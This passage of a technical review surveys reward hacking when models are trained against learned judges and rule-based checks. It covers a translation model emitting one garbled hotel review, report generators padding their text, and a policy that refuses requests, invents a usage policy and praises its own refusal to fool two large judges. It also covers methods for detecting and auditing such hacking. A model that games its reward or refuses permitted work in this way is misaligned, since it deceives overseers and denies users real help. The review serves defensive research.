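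| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |

BLEURT is a learned judge trained on quality ratings and synthetic data. Training a translation model with BLEURT as the reward raised its BLEURT score about as much as training with COMET raised the COMET score, so a developer who watched only the training metric would have thought both runs had succeeded. But the model trained with BLEURT had started to translate unrelated English sentences into the same garbled German hotel review. Two nearly identical versions made up 36% of its output on the test set. BLEURT gave the review 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you", and 0.87 when it was "123".

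Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews. These made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT's training data may have had the same bias. Contracts written from templates could cause a similar problem in extraction. If most loan agreements in the training data name the same lender, a policy could learn to write that lender's name everywhere, provided the judge did not penalise it.

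The collapse also depended on the direction of translation. Training with BLEURT as the reward ruined translation from English into German and Chinese, but for translation into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. A judge's safety as a reward may therefore depend on the kind of document.

Training against COMET or UniTE, which are also learned judges, did not collapse in any direction. It is less certain that the translations improved. BLEU fell, which could mean worse translations or just different wording, and no humans rated the results. COMET scores rose slightly under UniTE training, but this is weak evidence of improvement because both metrics build on the same pretrained language model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a shared base tend to move together.

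The team also tried combining the metric with the usual imitation loss on reference translations, and combining several metrics. Both add information about individual words, and the team reports that they made training more robust and improved the translations. An extraction project could do the same, because it already has gold answers to imitate.

### Rewards based on radiologists' judgements

Radiology research comes closer to addressing severity, because some of its metrics reflect what radiologists consider an error. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, to write the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Their main reward was RadCliQ, which combines four comparisons with the reference report: shared word sequences, embedding similarity, the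 conditions mentioned, and the medical entities and relations mentioned. RadCliQ's developers weighted these comparisons to agree with radiologists' assessments, so it is a very simple learned judge.

They also tried three of the simpler metrics as rewards. GLEU measures shared word sequences, BERTScore uses embeddings, and RadGraph-F1 compares entities and relations. The held-out measure was GREEN, the judge that counts matched findings and clinically significant errors. The table also shows an F1 score for 14 conditions, which the CheXbert classifier identifies in each report.

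| Reward | GREEN | F1 on conditions | RadGraph-F1 | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 32.7 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 33.1 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 206 |
| GLEU | 33.7 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 93 |

Training on RadCliQ, a reward fitted to expert judgement, improved every measure, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward. But the two ordinary similarity rewards improved GREEN slightly more. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that longer reports may explain this, since GREEN tends to give them higher scores. That could account for the small gap between GLEU and RadCliQ, but not for GLEU's gain of 4.6 points over the starting model, whose reports were almost exactly the same length.

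RadGraph-F1 failed as a reward. The policy cut its reports to less than half their length, and every measure except RadGraph-F1 got worse. RadGraph-F1 rose, but much less than it did when RadCliQ was the reward. This may be partly because the reward used a different variant of RadGraph-F1 from the one in the table. RadCliQ includes RadGraph-F1, but its other components probably kept the policy from exploiting it by leaving things out of the reports.

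These results don't show whether training with RadCliQ as the reward reduced the most dangerous errors. Neither GREEN nor the F1 score gives dangerous errors extra weight, so a model could improve on both while missing more collapsed lungs.

### Longer reports for a better GREEN score

GREEN itself is closer to the judge that Godoy proposed for extraction, since it separates significant errors from insignificant ones. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, used it to train two models that write X-ray reports. For each X-ray, the starting model wrote four reports, and GREEN scored each against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs using several related methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred report relative to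 the other. The judge scored only reports from the starting model, so the model being trained had fewer chances to exploit it than in GRPO, where the judge scores new outputs throughout training.

The policy still exploited the learned judge, GREEN. When Hein and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report from the older model, CheXagent, grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, compared with 58.4 for the radiologists' own reports. Most of the added text repeated findings already in the report.

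GREEN's formula suggests how repeating correct findings could raise a report's score. A report with four matched findings and two significant errors scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge counts repeated findings, writing the four matched findings twice raises the score to 8/10, or 0.80, without correcting either error.

As a remedy, the team divided the score by the report's relative length:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{words in report} / \text{words in reference},\; 1)}$$

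A report twice as long as the reference loses half its score, but a short report loses nothing, so the formula would not have prevented the RadGraph-F1 exploit of writing too little. The researchers used this length-penalised score only to choose training settings, because generating new preference pairs would have cost too much. Even so, the average length of DPO reports fell to 68.7 words.

For comparison, Hein and colleagues built a second set of pairs with BERTScore. The table shows DPO results on held-out X-rays, with GREEN scored out of 100. The last column averages four F1 scores for conditions that CheXbert identified, and neither judge used these scores in training.

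| Model | Judge that chose the pairs | GREEN | F1 on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | none | 24.9 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 32.5 | 51.4 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 28.5 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | none | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 38.7 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 35.2 | 55.0 |

For CheXagent, both judges improved the F1 score, but BERTScore improved it more, although it does not take clinical significance into account. Hein and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimised GREEN. For the stronger CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better than BERTScore, but only one of the four F1 scores rose significantly with either judge. A radiologist who examined reports for three X-rays seemed to prefer those produced after training with GREEN, which is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to settle the question.

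GREEN may become more useful once a model has stopped making obvious errors, which would explain the reversal. The same could happen in extraction, where a similarity reward deals well with gross errors and a severity judge might matter only once those are fixed. Results from two models are not enough to establish this.

### Plain word overlap as the safer reward

Other teams tested clinical metrics as rewards and decided against them. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) tried F1 on 14 conditions and RadGraph-F1, but trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chest X-ray reports with BLEU-4 as the reward. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words.

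Training with the F1 reward collapsed early in every attempt. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the reward's high variance across reports on the same X-ray. If the reference lists only one condition, for example, the score can move between 1 and 0 depending on whether a report names it. Variance may not fully explain the collapse, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. RadHiera's severity reward also compared lists of conditions, but it was used alongside other rewards and caused no reported collapse.

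Training with RadGraph-F1 as the reward was stable, but the metric rewarded strings of medical keywords. In one example, a readable report scored 0.50, while a jumble that began "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75. BLEU-4 ranked the two correctly, giving the readable report 0.167 and the jumble 0.029. RadVLM's policy had exploited RadGraph-F1 in a different way, by writing very little, so fixing only one of these exploits would not have made the reward safe.

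| Reward | F1 on conditions | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.474 | 0.118 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.480 | 0.123 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.506 | 0.143 |

BLEU-4 is not a clinical measure, yet training on it improved the clinical score more than training on RadGraph-F1 did. To find out why, Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and computed the advantages that BLEU-4 and the F1 reward would assign. Before reinforcement learning, the two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of reports, so BLEU-4 usually pushed the policy in the clinically right direction. The same report scored highest on both metrics in 61.9% of the groups of four, compared with about 25% by chance. After training, the signs matched for 80.5% of reports, and the highest-scoring report matched in 78.2% of groups.

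An extraction developer could run the same test before any training, with severity labels in place of the F1 score. If the similarity reward and the labels mostly rank the same records higher, a judge would add little. The agreement rate should exclude groups where all the samples have the same severity grade, because those would hide disagreements about the rare severe errors.

Guo and colleagues' success was not due to BLEU-4 alone. Although BLEU-4 is a crude and transparent reward, they also had to change the training method to protect against drift. Every three epochs, they reset the policy to its best checkpoint so far on validation data and measured later KL penalties from there. Without these resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. Without any KL penalty, the reward fell towards zero early in the run.

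A study of three-dimensional scans reached a similar conclusion with a more careful set of rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, trained a model to write reports on CT scans and compared four rewards:

- FORTE, which extracts keywords for the size, location, features and diagnosis of each abnormality and matches them with a table of synonyms;
- RaTE-Score, which relies on a trained model;
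- RadBERT, a classifier that checks only which diseases the report names;
- an average of three general measures of word overlap.

Training with FORTE as the reward gave the best balance between clinical accuracy and language. With RaTE-Score as the reward, the language scores fell substantially, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of reward hacking. This drop is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the hotel review or the repeated findings, because word-overlap scores also fall when a model words the same finding differently. RadBERT was less effective because it did not reward good descriptions of abnormalities.

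Training with FORTE raised the RadBERT score by an average of 11% on data similar to the training data and by 32% on data from other sources. In one dataset, accuracy improved substantially for 39.6% of cases but declined for 21.9%. Radiologists drafted chest reports 29.6% faster with the finished model. They tested only the version trained with FORTE, so this result cannot be used to compare FORTE with the other rewards.

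FORTE's synonym tables list harmless variations by hand, so "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" can earn the same reward. A judge is supposed to learn these equivalences instead. The tables suit fields with a limited vocabulary but fail on paraphrases that nobody listed.

### Judges that fooled the measuring instrument too

Open-ended answers are harder to judge because there is no reference to compare them with. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up like the one in the over-optimisation experiments. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written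 reasoning before giving one.

After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test, but they had very different effects on the policies trained against them.

Policies trained with the immediate judges over-optimised in the usual way. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold judge, so by that measure alone the reasoning judges had solved the problem. In one comparison, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored much higher than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge.

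However, the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that praised the refusal as appropriate. The gold judge gave such answers high marks, even though its prompt contained safeguards against answers written to win high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, this small policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

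This failure is more serious than the earlier ones because the independent measure failed too. GPT-4o had exposed the mathematics policy's symbols and gibberish, and BLEU and COMET had exposed the hotel review. Here, two large judges that were not used directly to train the policy both approved its worthless answers, and the researchers discovered the trick by reading those answers.

The finding seems to conflict with the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, where policies trained with reasoning judges usually reached lower quality. The similarity between the training judges and the gold judge could explain both results. Raychev's gold judge answered immediately, whereas Liu's wrote out its reasoning, and each gave its highest scores to policies trained with judges that worked the same way. Liu and colleagues also found that their reasoning judges needed access to the gold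 judge's reasoning, as training them only to predict its scores worked less well. Giving the immediate judges written criteria from the gold judge did not bring them level with the reasoning judges. A policy may therefore have done well partly because its judge had inherited the gold judge's blind spots.

It also seems to conflict with the mathematics results, where the judge that gave direct verdicts was the most robust. An important difference is that xVerify compared each answer with a reference, and an invented usage policy is unlikely to pass as equivalent to "45°". Extraction usually has gold answers during training, so it is more like mathematics in this respect, at least for fields with one right value.

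In free-text fields, the policy may write text to persuade the judge instead of recording what the document contains. In the loan example, it could fill the purpose field with a sentence explaining why the purpose is confidential. A separate comments field would give it even more opportunity to do this. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the judge one value at a time and leaving out any explanation from the policy.

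Training with a reasoning judge also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours.

### Judges in extraction so far

In extraction and closely related tasks, judges have so far had narrower roles. ReceiptBench's judge only compared certain values with the gold answer, and the experiments didn't separate its effect from that of the fixed rules.

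Mem-α and AutoGraph-R1 provide better evidence, because their developers measured success in a later task. Mem-α did worse without its judge's ratings of memory entries. When AutoGraph-R1's graphs had to supply facts, it relied entirely on a judge's verdicts for its reward. Its final answers still improved in word overlap with the correct answers, a measure that did not depend on the judge.

Both judges assessed only whether information was present or suitable. Neither had to decide whether a missing initial would matter to a registry, and neither had learned from human labels of how serious an error is. These systems show that a judge's verdicts can improve a policy that writes structured records, but they don't test Godoy's proposal to learn the seriousness of errors.

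## Checking the reward before and during training

A developer can find some of these faults without training a policy. Scoring a response that contains only an opening brace would have revealed the fault in the mathematics judge, and scoring a report with every finding written twice would probably have revealed the one in GREEN. Other faults appear only after training has changed the policy, so the checks have to continue during the run.

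### Scoring deliberately bad answers

Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes document pages. They trained it with GRPO on a reward with 34 components, twelve of which are penalties for faults such as repetition or an unfinished table. Before training, they tested every component on constructed answers. The tests led to three rules:

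- A component with nothing to compare must return zero. A fixed middle score had given an empty answer a quarter of the summed score.
- A check on order must also require content, because an empty sequence is trivially in order.
- A check on counts or labels must also require correct placement. Otherwise an answer with everything in the wrong place still scores well.

Extraction rewards can easily break the first rule. The loan agreement has no guarantor, so under exact match a record with null in all four fields gets one field right and earns 0.25. If a company filing left 300 of the 369 fields in its schema empty, a blank record would earn 0.81.

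A developer could score these versions of a loan record before training:

| Constructed answer | Example | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| empty | null in every field | no reward |
| overlong | the whole contract pasted into the purpose field | less than a short correct answer |
| repeated | each guarantor listed twice | less than the list without repeats |
| misplaced | the lender's name in the borrower field | no credit for that field |

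Extract-0's list formula passes the repetition test, because three guarantors listed twice score $2 \times 3 / (6 + 3) = 0.67$.

Rangapur and colleagues control length by multiplying the seven main content scores by a factor that shrinks when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference. For a 5,000-character page, an output three times as long keeps about 44% of those scores, and an output half as long keeps about 91%. They also subtract a penalty for long outputs. They don't subtract one for short outputs, because that can make an empty output score higher than one containing half the page.

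### When one component takes over

Reward components that are sensible individually can still combine badly, because in GRPO a component's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group. Suppose the table score has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the formatting score has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The products are 0.01 and 0.03, so the formatting score has three times the influence of the table score despite having a fifth of the weight.

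This happened in one of the OCRia-1 team's runs. Within ten steps, formatting had become the largest contributor to the ranking of samples, and the table component's contribution had halved. The table scores got worse.

A published remedy is to divide each component by its own standard deviation within the group, much as EAGER does. This made things worse for penalties, because when only one sample in a group of twelve has a penalty, its normalised value is −3.3 whether the penalty was 0.05 or 1. In a run with this normalisation, the policy removed all formatting, which avoided the formatting penalty, and the overall score fell. Rangapur and colleagues then designed a version that leaves penalties out of the normalisation, but they have tested it only on stored samples. They trained OCRia-1 with hand-tuned weights, which the program reduces for groups of components whose scores have stopped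 varying.

A penalty for severe extraction errors would also be zero for most samples. Normalising it could teach a policy to leave the borrower's name blank, since a blank avoids the penalty for a wrong name. Developers should therefore log, from the first steps of training, how much each reward component contributes to the advantages.

### Searching for wrong outputs that earn reward

Constructed answers test for faults that the developer has thought of. Fuzzing extends this by automatically generating many altered outputs and looking for wrong ones that the reward accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzed three kinds of checker: for arithmetic answers, small Python functions, and JSON commands for tasks such as sending an email. Each checker had a deliberately buggy version and a stricter one.

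The buggy checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong JSON commands and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them. The JSON result is the most relevant to extraction, and Ray also added its checks one at a time:

| Check added | Wrong commands accepted |
|---|---|
| required keys are present | 87.4% |
| the command's name is right | 74.8% |
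| the values are right | 37.4% |
| no extra keys | 24.8% |
| no duplicate keys | 12.4% |
| nothing surrounds the JSON | 0% |

Checking the values missed more than a third of the wrong outputs. An extracted record could contain "borrower_name" twice, once with the right name and once with a wrong one. If the reward program keeps the right name and the lender's software keeps the wrong one, the policy earns full reward even though the lender gets the wrong name.

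The search needed little feedback, finding an accepted wrong answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials. But Ray had planted the bugs and drawn the attempts from a fixed set of templates, so these numbers don't estimate how quickly a language model would find a fault. The study involved no language-model training.

It also tested existing software. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers by the study's stricter standard. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could parse only 76% of outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong commands only because it could not parse any of them. Developers should therefore count parsing failures separately and test the checker on correct answers in unusual formats.

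The fuzzing set for a learned judge should include the worthless answers that fooled the mathematics judges and the paired edits that test whether the judge can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Measuring the reward against an exact answer

The share of wrong outputs a reward accepts doesn't show how it ranks two imperfect outputs. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this ranking before training. Their task has an exact answer, so they could then track the true score throughout training.

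The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which gives 124,416 possible cases. A program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward is an F1 score for the features the explanation cites, with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

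The researchers weakened this reward in several ways. For each version, they estimated the selection error, which is the probability that the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two random seeds.

| Training reward | Selection error | Final true score | Effect |
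|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | improvement |
| cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | padding |
| recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | padding |
| stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 | almost no learning signal |
| 15% random errors in detecting citations | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | weaker learning |
| language model detects the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 | no measurable harm |

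The second row shows the clearest reward hacking. Citing every feature is always enough to settle the decision, so the policy learned to cite about eight features when only three mattered. In the first of two runs, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. An extraction judge that only checks whether the necessary information is present would reward the same behaviour.

Selection error alone did not predict the damage. The reward for a correct decision had the highest selection error, but nearly every sample received full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also measured whether a reward tends to score too high or too low, and how often it gives every sample in a group the same score. For the same selection error and share of steps with a learning signal, rewards that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage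 as those that scored too low.

In ten runs with a second implementation, the reward for sufficient citations again did worse than the exact reward every time, and significantly worse in seven. The loss was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs.

The language-model judge did well, but its task was only to identify which features an explanation cited. This supports using a judge to decide whether two values match, but is little evidence of whether one can grade severity. The judge's selection error also comes from the training cases, whereas the table's other values come from a separate test set.

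An average can also hide reward hacking. On real access policies, the padding model had the highest F1, 0.779, because citing nearly everything raised its recall to 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. An extraction run should report precision and recall separately for each critical field.

### Finding when hacking begins

A loan-extraction project has no exact score to compare with the proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with CHERRL, a set-up that plants a known fault in a judge. One judge scores each answer against written criteria, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record the first judge's score separately.

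They date the start of hacking to the step where two measures have both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total and the first score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. They repeat this with twelve pairs of thresholds and take the most common starting step.

Hacking appeared in six of eight settings. In the other two, the planted feature may have been too rare for the policy to find in the time available. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps.

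| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| health advice | reassuring closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| health advice | a particular closing phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| following instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| following instructions | a three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| health advice | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| following instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

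Features that were common in bad answers took longer to spread, probably because the ordinary part of the reward discouraged them. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but they show that a run can pass a check at step 100 and still go wrong later.

The researchers also tested whether a language-model agent could use training logs to find when hacking began. The agent saw prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the separate scores. It compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change occurred, and then searched around the point where the count rose. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores didn't help.

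All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also fairly visible. A policy that dropped middle initials would be harder to notice, although a program could count the omissions.

Independent tests did not always show the damage either. The self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted fault. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. An extraction project therefore needs human checks as well as a second judge.

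### How many records people must check

Suppose 1% of records contain a severe error before training, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number of records $n$ to check at each of two checkpoints:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

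Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. At 5% significance, the test reports a difference 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.960. At 80% power, it detects a real rise to 2% four times out of five, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842. The calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.1719 + 0.842 \times 0.1718)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

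Detecting a rise to 1.5% instead would take about 7,750 records per checkpoint.

Oversampling records that a program has flagged, for example because a second model extracted a different name, amount or date, can reduce this number. If group $j$ makes up a share $\pi_j$ of all records, has an error rate $p_j$ and contributes $n_j$ records to the audit, the overall estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{p} = \sum_j \pi_j \hat{p}_j, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \sum_j \frac{\pi_j^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)}{n_j}$$

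The variance is smallest when $n_j$ is proportional to $\pi_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. The table uses this allocation for the rise in error rate from 1% to 2%. The second column gives the power if the error rate doubles in both groups, and the last column gives the power if all the new errors appear in unflagged records.

| Severe errors in flagged records | Records per checkpoint | Power if new errors are unflagged |
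|---|---|---|
| no flags, random sample | 2,300 | 80% |
| 40% of errors in 20% of records | 2,200 | 77% |
| 80% of errors in 20% of records | 1,460 | 62% |
| 90% of errors in 10% of records | 790 | 43% |

The saving depends on how well the flags work. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the 500 translations with the highest risk scores had a major-error rate of 28.0%, compared with an estimated 2.9% overall, but the riskiest fifth of the collection contained only 40.0% of the major errors. With flags of that quality, oversampling would save only about 5% of the work. A panel of language models labelled the errors in that study, so human labels might give different figures.

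The audit results must also be weighted because flagged records are oversampled. In the third row, they are a fifth of all records but half the sample. If 29 of 730 flagged records and 2 of 730 others have severe errors, the raw rate is 2.1%, but the weighted estimate is $0.2 \times 0.040 + 0.8 \times 0.003$, or about 1.0%. A developer who relied on the raw rate would wrongly conclude that the severe error rate had doubled.

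Sampling groups out of proportion to their size can make an estimate less accurate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen when an automatic score is confident but human verdicts still vary, and it recommends starting with proportional sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's accuracy on exam questions from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group contributed equally, and 2.46 when groups contributed in proportion to size. Proportional sampling saves little checking when severe errors are rare, so a first audit could sample proportionally and use its results to plan later ones.

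A judge is a poor replacement for this audit. Choi and colleagues compare the human labels needed to check outputs directly with those needed to measure a judge's error rates and correct its verdicts. If $\theta$ is the share of records with severe errors, $s$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $a$ the share of other records it wrongly calls severe, the ratio is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

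Even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, it saves labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. The speech-recognition judge caught 11 of 13 significant errors and raised 2 false alarms among 37 others. At those rates, and with severe errors in 1% of records, $\eta$ is about 0.12, so using the judge would require about eight times as many human labels as a direct audit. In Choi and colleagues' tests on exam questions, only 6 of 56 pairs of models passed the threshold, although the judges were generally accurate.

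### One run for the loan agreement

For the four-field loan agreement, with the record intended for registering the lender's claim, a training run could combine these checks as follows.

A rule-based program first checks that the output is valid JSON with the right keys and types, then standardises each value and compares it with the gold answer. If a value matches, it is accepted as correct without going to the judge, as in the hybrid used for mathematics. The judge assesses only the values that don't match, one at a time, using the gold answer, the relevant passage and the intended use.

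A match or harmless difference earns 1, a minimal error 0.5, a missing value 0 and a significant error −1. An invented value also earns −1, and a correctly empty field earns 0. The total is divided by the number of fields that have a gold value, and cannot go below −1. These are the rewards for some possible outputs:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| gold answer | 1.00 |
| "Smith, John P.", judged harmless | 1.00 |
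| borrower's name missing | 0.67 |
| correct values plus an invented guarantor | 0.67 |
| "John Smith", judged significant | 0.33 |
| null in every field | 0 |
| invalid JSON | −1.00 |

Invalid JSON has to receive the minimum reward. If it received 0, breaking the format would score higher than submitting a record with mostly wrong values. The starting policy also has to get most fields right already, because leaving a field blank is the better choice whenever a value is more likely to be significantly wrong than right.

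Every 20 steps, a held-out judge from a different model family scores the records the policy extracts from the same 300 documents. A program tracks the share of blank fields, the length of text values, and the share of mismatched values that the training judge accepts. If the training judge accepts more mismatches while exact matches become rarer, the policy may be learning to exploit its errors. A person also reads the 50 highest-scoring records that contain a mismatch.

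If the flags capture about 80% of severe errors, experts audit 1,460 records before training and again at steps 200, 400 and 600. At two minutes per record, the four audits would take about 195 hours. Three of CHERRL's six runs started hacking before step 200, so the automatic checks have to detect hacking between audits.

Training stops if the reward rises while the held-out judge's score falls at two checks in a row, if an audit finds a significant rise in severe errors, or if a reader finds a repeated trick. The developer then returns to the last checkpoint that passed an audit. The developer can keep a KL penalty, but it acts much like early stopping and cannot replace these checks.

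Once training stops, experts grade a random sample of the policy's new mismatches and every mismatch on which the two judges disagree. The developer adds these labels to the old ones, retrains the judge and repeats the tests on constructed answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, pooling labels from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its supervised version was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from over-optimisation. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds.

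The evidence for these parts varies, and none of these studies tested them together.

| Part of the run | Basis |
|---|---|
| rules first, judge for mismatches | tested in mathematics |
| judge that grades severity for a given use | tested on fixed speech transcripts, not as a training reward |
| values of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 | reasoned; ReceiptBench tested a similar scheme |
| held-out judge | tested; exposed hacking in mathematics but missed the invented refusals |
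| tracking accepted mismatches | reasoned |
| size of the human audit | calculated from a standard formula; the quality of the flags is assumed |
| stopping rule | reasoned, including its thresholds |
| relabelling and retraining the judge | tested with small models and simulated annotators |
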